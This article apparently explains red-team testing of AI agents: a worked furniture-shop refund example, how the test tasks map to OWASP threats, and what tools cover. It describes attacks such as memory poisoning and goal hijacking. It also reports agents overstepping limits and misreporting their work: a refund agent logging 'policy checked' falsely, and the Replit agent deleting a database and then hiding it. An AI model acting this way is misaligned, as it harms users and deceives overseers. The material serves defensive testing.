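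The blast radius task assumes that one agent has failed and measures the consequences. Testers record which systems the damage reaches, whether the owner can isolate the agent while essential services keep running, and whether the fault recurs when the agent goes back into service. They should repeat the test with agents that have different levels of access, since the results for a minor agent reveal little about the effects of a failure in the coordinator.

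### Load, cost and suppliers

An agent that runs on rented computers may stay online under heavy load while the bill keeps rising. Huang therefore includes tests of budget caps and cost alerts alongside the usual tests of memory and processing power. Testers also check whether the agent still behaves sensibly when an outside service refuses its requests. Before putting those services under load, testers should get permission from the companies that run them.

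The supplier task covers software libraries, plugins, outside services and the model's weights. Testers work on a separate copy of the system and record whether code review, automated scans or the final checks before release detect a changed component. If only the final checks detect it, the owner is relying on a single defense.

### Worked example: the refund agent

All the figures in this example are invented. The furniture shop's refund agent may pay up to $200 per case. It shares a memory with a second agent, which answers delivery questions. During a test, a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved refunds for a batch of orders, and the delivery agent saves the claim in the shared memory. The refund agent reads it there and starts paying the refunds.

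An alarm sounds only after 25 wrong refunds of $200 each, so the shop can lose $5,000 by then. If the agent has to stop for a review after every five refunds, the most the shop can lose before someone looks is $1,000. This limit works even if the alarm can't tell wrong refunds from right ones, because every refund counts toward it. But a shop with 60 refunds a day would need 12 reviews a day, and a reviewer who approves them without looking allows another $1,000 in losses each time.

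The loss stays at $5,000 only if the payments stop when the alarm sounds. If the agent pays one refund a minute and nobody responds for half an hour, the shop loses another $6,000. Similarly, if the shop runs three copies of the agent and each has its own cap, the combined limit is $3,000.

A narrow authorization test would miss the fault because every refund is within the $200 limit. The memory task would show that the refund agent accepts a note without checking it, and the multi-agent task would show that it trusts the delivery agent on a matter outside that agent's role. The supervision task would reveal the late alarm. The blast radius task would measure the total loss, and the traceability task would show whether the shop can connect each refund to the note and the customer's message.

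The report should present this as one finding, with:

- **The test case:** the versions and permissions of both agents, the memory settings, the number of attempts and how many led to a refund.
- **The evidence:** the false note, the agent that wrote it, the test payments, and the times of the alarm and the response.
- **The impact:** up to $5,000 before the alarm, plus whatever the agent pays before someone stops it.
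- **The fixes:** take approvals from the order system instead of the shared memory, add a cap across all copies of the agent, and sound the alarm earlier.
- **The retest:** the same measurements after the changes, including whether honest customers still get their refunds.

Huang suggests measures that apply here, including the share of attempts that succeed, the time to containment and the number of undetected malicious actions.

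### What the tools can do

Little evidence seems to have been published on how well the twelve tasks work in practice. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025), by the security vendor Snyk, recommends applying the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) guide because older methods fall short for systems that have memory and can adapt. The CSA's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is more detailed. It was released on June 15 as part of the same joint initiative with the OWASP AI Exchange.

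PyRIT is a free Microsoft tool that sends attack prompts to a model, adapts them to its replies, and scores and logs the results. The table's first two columns summarize the evaluation's conclusions about agent tests, and the last column gives the remaining work.

| Agent test | PyRIT support in June 2026 | Work left for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Role escalation | Yes, with custom prompts | Check the agent's actual permissions |
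| Goal manipulation | Yes | Compare the agent's actions with its goal |
| Memory poisoning | Yes, judged by the model's replies | Inspect the stored memory |
| Tool misuse | Partial | Record real tool calls and their effects |
| Behavior over long periods | Partial | Look for gradual changes |
| Agent's internal state | No | Connect the test to the agent's own records |
| Coordination between agents | No | Build a custom test |

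"Yes" overstates PyRIT's coverage of role escalation and memory poisoning. As the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges, PyRIT doesn't represent an agent's real permissions, memory or tools. Its memory test gives the model a false account of a past event and checks whether the model refuses to act on it. The test can pass a model that would still act on a false note in its real memory, or fail one for agreeing to a forbidden action that the access controls would block.

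The evaluation also gives percentages, such as 80% support for agent tests based on prompts and 40% for checks of the whole system, but doesn't explain how the evaluators calculated them. An appendix reports 18 refusals out of 20 memory prompts and 19 out of 20 tool prompts. These look like sample output and shouldn't be cited as measurements of a model. The scoring program could output only "yes" or "no", yet each set includes one "ambiguous" response, and the listed next step is to run the tests.

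Other tools fill some of the gaps. AgentDojo, which CAISI used for its hijacking tests, checks what an attack changed in its simulated settings. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to Huang, but a good score doesn't show that the client's own agent is safe. Agentic Radar maps an agent's workflow and lists its tools, which helps testers prepare. Conventional programs such as Burp Suite can test the interfaces through which an agent receives commands, and dependency scanners cover part of the supplier task. OWASP also published an overview of agent red teaming tools in the second quarter of 2026, with criteria for choosing a vendor.

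The version of PyRIT the Alliance evaluated could try hundreds of false approvals on the refund agent's model and log every reply. A person would still have to inspect the shared memory, count the test payments and time the alarm. Later versions may support more of these tests.

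## Matching the agent tests to OWASP's list of agent threats

After running all twelve agent tasks on the refund agent, a team can check whether the tasks missed any threats by comparing them with the list that OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) maintains in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025). The comparison also helps the team fix the problems it finds, because ASI numbers each threat and lists countermeasures for it. For a finding labeled T1, for example, the team can look up advice on protecting an agent's memory.

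### The threat list and its questions

OWASP dates the first version of the list to February 17, 2025, less than four weeks after the red teaming guide came out. It had 15 threats, T1 to T15, as the slides *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Part I* (Torkura, 2025) confirm. Version 1.1 added two more in December 2025. T16 is the abuse of protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). T17 is a compromised supply chain.

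*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) calls version 1.1 "a minor update". The editing was light, and one passage in version 1.1 still says that ASI has added no supply chain threat because another OWASP list covers it. A test report should state which version it used, since "all the ASI threats" meant 15 threats until December 2025 and has meant 17 since.

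The list covers only threats that are new with agents or work differently in them. For ordinary software flaws and most problems with document retrieval, ASI refers readers to other OWASP lists. It then uses six questions to lead readers from an agent's features to the threats that apply:

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide for itself which steps to take? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behavior; T8 untraceability |
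| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools, commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to do its job? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers; T15 manipulation of people |
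| Does it work with other agents? | T12 poisoned communication between agents; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on groups of agents |

The questions help most with simple systems. If the furniture shop's mail sorter follows fixed steps, remembers nothing and only moves messages into folders, it might get a yes only on tools, which leaves six threats. The refund agent plans its steps, keeps a memory, makes payments, checks who is asking, refers large refunds to staff and works with the delivery agent. It gets six yeses, so the questions don't rule out any threats. The shop still has to go through the threats one by one and drop any that can't occur, such as T11 if the agent can't run code.

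### How the two documents are connected

The guide has no T-numbers because the threat list didn't exist yet. The ASI paper recommends the guide for threat modeling. OWASP also lists red teaming as a countermeasure for three threats. For T7, testers should look for inconsistencies between an agent's output and its expected reasoning. For T13, they should test regularly, and for T17, they should simulate supply chain attacks.

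The origins of the documents also overlap. ASI acknowledges earlier work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Precize, among others. The twelve tasks also draw on Precize's work, and Huang is a core contributor to the ASI paper. Agreement between the tasks and the threats is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than it would be if unconnected groups had written them. *Agentic AI Top10 Vulnerability*, by Manral, Huang and Sheriff, leaves three subjects for later: timing attacks, the extraction of an agent's contents, and covert channels. None has its own entry among the twelve tasks or the 17 threats.

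### The tasks and the threats side by side

Neither document matches the tasks to the T-numbers, so the matches in the table are unofficial. They come from comparing what each task checks with how version 1.1 describes each threat.

| Agent task | Threat | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization and control hijacking | T3, T9 | Close for T3, partial for T9 |
| 2. Checker-out-of-the-loop | T10 | Partial |
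| 3. Critical system interaction | None; T2 is nearest | The task measures a consequence |
| 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | T6 | Close |
| 5. Hallucination exploitation | T5 | Close |
| 6. Impact chain and blast radius | None | The task measures a consequence |
| 7. Knowledge base poisoning | T1 | Partial |
| 8. Memory and context manipulation | T1 | Close |
| 9. Multi-agent exploitation | T12, T13, T14, T16 | Close, but one task covers four threats |
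| 10. Resource and service exhaustion | T4 | Close |
| 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | T17 | Close |
| 12. Untraceability | T8 | Close |

Seven threats each have their own closely matching task, four share the multi-agent task, and two have a partial match. A team that completes only the twelve tasks therefore covers at most 13 of the 17 threats and misses T2, T7, T11 and T15.

### The doubtful matches

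The **human-checker task** is about alerts that don't arrive, while T10 is about reviewers getting too many requests. In one of ASI's examples, an attacker makes an expense-claims agent send its reviewers thousands of minor approval requests, until they approve serious fraud without looking. This attack would work even if every alert arrived on time. To cover T10, the shop could mix a few wrong refunds into a reviewer's normal work, then raise the workload and record how many the reviewer catches at each level. Huang's test of repeated false alarms is similar, but it measures the monitoring rather than the reviewer.

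**Critical systems** and **blast radius** have no T-number because they concern what happens after an attack succeeds. The ASI paper mentions critical systems under tool misuse, which is more dangerous in that setting, and blast radius under T9, since a stolen identity enlarges it. Testers should give these findings the number of whatever caused the damage. In the refund agent example, the $5,000 loss began with a false note in the shared memory, so it belongs under T1.

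**Knowledge base poisoning** is closest to T1, and Manral and colleagues planned to merge it with their entry on memory. But T1 mainly covers what an agent stores as it works. ASI leaves poisoned training data and reference documents largely to the Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose 2025 edition has entries for both. If someone alters the shop's returns policy, the report should cite that list as well.

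The **authorization task** includes forged commands, which covers part of T9, but it doesn't clearly cover theft of the agent's own identity. An attacker who finds the agent's access key in badly secured storage can use it to reach the payment system directly, bypassing the agent and its guardrails. Sending prompts to the agent won't reveal this weakness, so testers have to check where the keys are stored, how long they last and whether the owner can revoke them.

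The **multi-agent task** needs the most care, because a team could mark it complete after testing only one of its four threats. Testing whether outsiders can change messages covers T12. Testing T13 requires a rogue agent, and testing T14 requires a person who exploits how agents delegate work. T16 can affect an agent that works alone, since MCP connects agents to tools, which is probably why ASI lists T16 under the question about tools. A team that skips the multi-agent task because it has only one agent would therefore never test that agent's MCP connections.

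### Threats without a task

The guide does have tests relevant to T2, T7, T11 and T15, but they are in the checklists for the four phases. If one team handles the agent and another handles the rest of the software, each may assume the other is running these tests.

In tool misuse (T2), the attacker gets the agent to do harm with tools it is allowed to use. ASI's example is a booking agent that reserves 500 seats instead of one. An agent can pass every permission test and still fail here, as the refund agent did. The implementation checklist's items on tools apply, including one on attacks that chain several tools. The evidence should include the actual tool calls and amounts.

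Unexpected code execution (T11) belongs to the system phase, where OWASP includes tests of whether code can escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The report should record whether harmless test code ran, where it ran and what it could reach.

In T15, an attacker uses the agent to deceive the person who relies on it. For instance, the agent gives an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier and the employee sends the money, so the attack works whatever payment permissions the agent has. The runtime checklist covers excessive trust and social engineering, but the tests need employees who behave as they normally would, so the shop must decide beforehand what to tell them about the test.

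### Harm without an attacker

Misaligned and deceptive behavior (T7) is the hardest threat to test by simulating an attacker, because it can arise without one. ASI's summary describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", usually because they pursue a goal at the expense of a rule. In one of its examples, a home security agent approves suspicious access requests because refusing them would annoy the user.

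ASI isn't consistent about this. Its longer description of T7 also includes attackers who use prompt injection. In its office assistant example, an attacker makes the agent send out private data while it shows the user a normal email summary. Testers can simulate that attack in the usual way. A report on T7 testing should therefore state whether an attacker was involved.

When there is no attacker, testers have to create a conflict and watch how the agent handles it. Suppose the shop tells the refund agent to close 95% of disputes within a day. The testers submit difficult cases from honest customers, with no hidden instructions. If the agent starts paying refunds that the policy forbids, it has put the target above the rule. If it records "policy checked" without opening the policy, it has also given a false account of its work. The testers can detect both by comparing the agent's explanations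 with the order records and tool calls.

A clean result is hard to interpret because the testers choose the conflicts, and the agent may misbehave only in one they didn't think of. It may also recognize that it is being tested. OWASP describes T7 as "at an early stage". The model phase includes alignment tests and the runtime phase includes checks on the agent's limits, but an agent with goals, tools and a long task may behave differently from the model alone.

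In the best-known incident of this kind, a Replit coding agent that nobody had attacked deleted a real database and then produced false test results that hid the failure. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it". ASI blames weak separation between the test and live systems, among other things. An ordinary system test could have found that weakness without predicting what the agent would do.

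### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners for the list. Clients are more likely to know this list than the T-numbers, and a test report may use only the ASI codes.

One of the project's stated goals was to map the Top 10 to the threat list, and the official mapping is in the Top 10 itself. The threat column below is an unofficial, narrower match. It relies mostly on Promptfoo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which illustrates nine of the ten entries with scenarios very close to ASI's. ASI04 matches T17 by subject. The incidents are the ones Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch.

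| Top 10 entry | Nearest threat | Nearest agent task | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 | 4 | EchoLeak: an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | T2 | None | Amazon Q, a coding agent |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3 | 1 | None named |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T17 | 11 | An exploit of GitHub's MCP connection |
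| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | None | AutoGPT ran an attacker's code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | 7, 8 | False entries in Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12 | 9 | None named |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 | 5, 6 | None named |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | T15 | None | None named |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T13 | 9 | Replit |

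The blast radius task fits the Top 10 better than the longer list, because ASI08 covers any fault that spreads from agent to agent. ASI10 also covers part of T7, because OWASP includes misaligned agents that nobody has compromised. But resource overload (T4), untraceability (T8) and overwhelmed reviewers (T10) have no entries of their own, so a report arranged by the Top 10 could leave out spending limits and logs without the omission being obvious.

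Four entries in the list had no named incident supporting them, including the two that deal most directly with messages and failures passing between agents, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that "these are not theoretical risks". The evidence for attacks on single agents was much stronger.

OWASP's documents also classify the same incidents differently. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker put a destructive instruction into the agent's public code, and Amazon unknowingly released it to thousands of developers, but the instruction failed to run as intended. The ASI paper lists this case under supply chain compromise, while the launch announcement lists it under tool misuse. The paper lists Replit's deleted database under supply chain compromise, and the announcement lists it under rogue agents. Both classifications are defensible in each case, because one describes how the problem entered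 the system and the other describes what the agent did. But two testers could give the same finding different codes, so a client should compare the findings rather than the number of findings under each code.

### How much the lists leave out

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's ASI scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 126 threats (65.3%). It gave direct and specific countermeasures for 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%), indirect guidance for 98, and minimal guidance for the other 67. The next two frameworks each reached 62.2%, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reached 48.7%.

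These percentages depend on how the study divided the subject. Its taxonomy has 34 items on data leakage and seven on injection, so guidance on leakage counts for almost five times as much. The study also scored advice on protection rather than tests. Still, if the leading framework offers little guidance on a third of the items, a test that covers all 17 threats can still miss a lot, and testers have to use the threat model of the particular system to identify the rest.

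In its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Cisco found the Top 10 lists useful for planning red team exercises but deliberately narrow, short on detail about how attacks appear in practice, and hard to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, though it also supports the OWASP project. The criticism is fair if someone treats a Top 10 as a test plan. The longer threat list helps somewhat because it includes several attack scenarios for most threats and six sets of countermeasures.

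### Checking a test report's coverage

The client should begin with the six questions and list the threats that apply to its agent, preferably before reading the tester's conclusions. It should then look for a test case and evidence for each threat, not just a heading or a code. Promptfoo, for example, has a preset that scans for all ten entries of the Top 10, so "tested against the OWASP Top 10" might describe a single automated run. As with PyRIT, the client should ask which parts of the real system the testers examined.

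*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, states its coverage clearly. It lists the 8 of 17 threats (47%) and 6 of the Top 10 entries that it covers, so readers can see that it omits all four multi-agent threats. The eight include T2, T11 and T15, three of the four threats for which the guide has no agent task. The 47% refers to coverage by the categories in the paper's taxonomy, not to the share of attacks the guardrails stop.

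A test report should go one step further and give each threat a status. These invented entries for the refund agent show how:

| Threat | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | Tested | The false note, the agent that saved it, the refunds that followed and the number of attempts |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behavior | Partly tested | Attacks by prompt injection only; no conflicts between targets and rules |
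| T10 Overwhelmed reviewers | Partly tested | Times of alarms; no test of reviewers under a heavy workload |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | Not applicable | Configuration records showing that the agent can't run code |
| T15 Manipulation of people | Not tested | No employees took part |

An entry marked "not applicable" needs evidence as much as one marked "tested" does, because whether a threat applies depends on how the agent is set up. If the shop later gives the refund agent a tool that runs code, the entry for T11 immediately changes from "not applicable" to "not tested".
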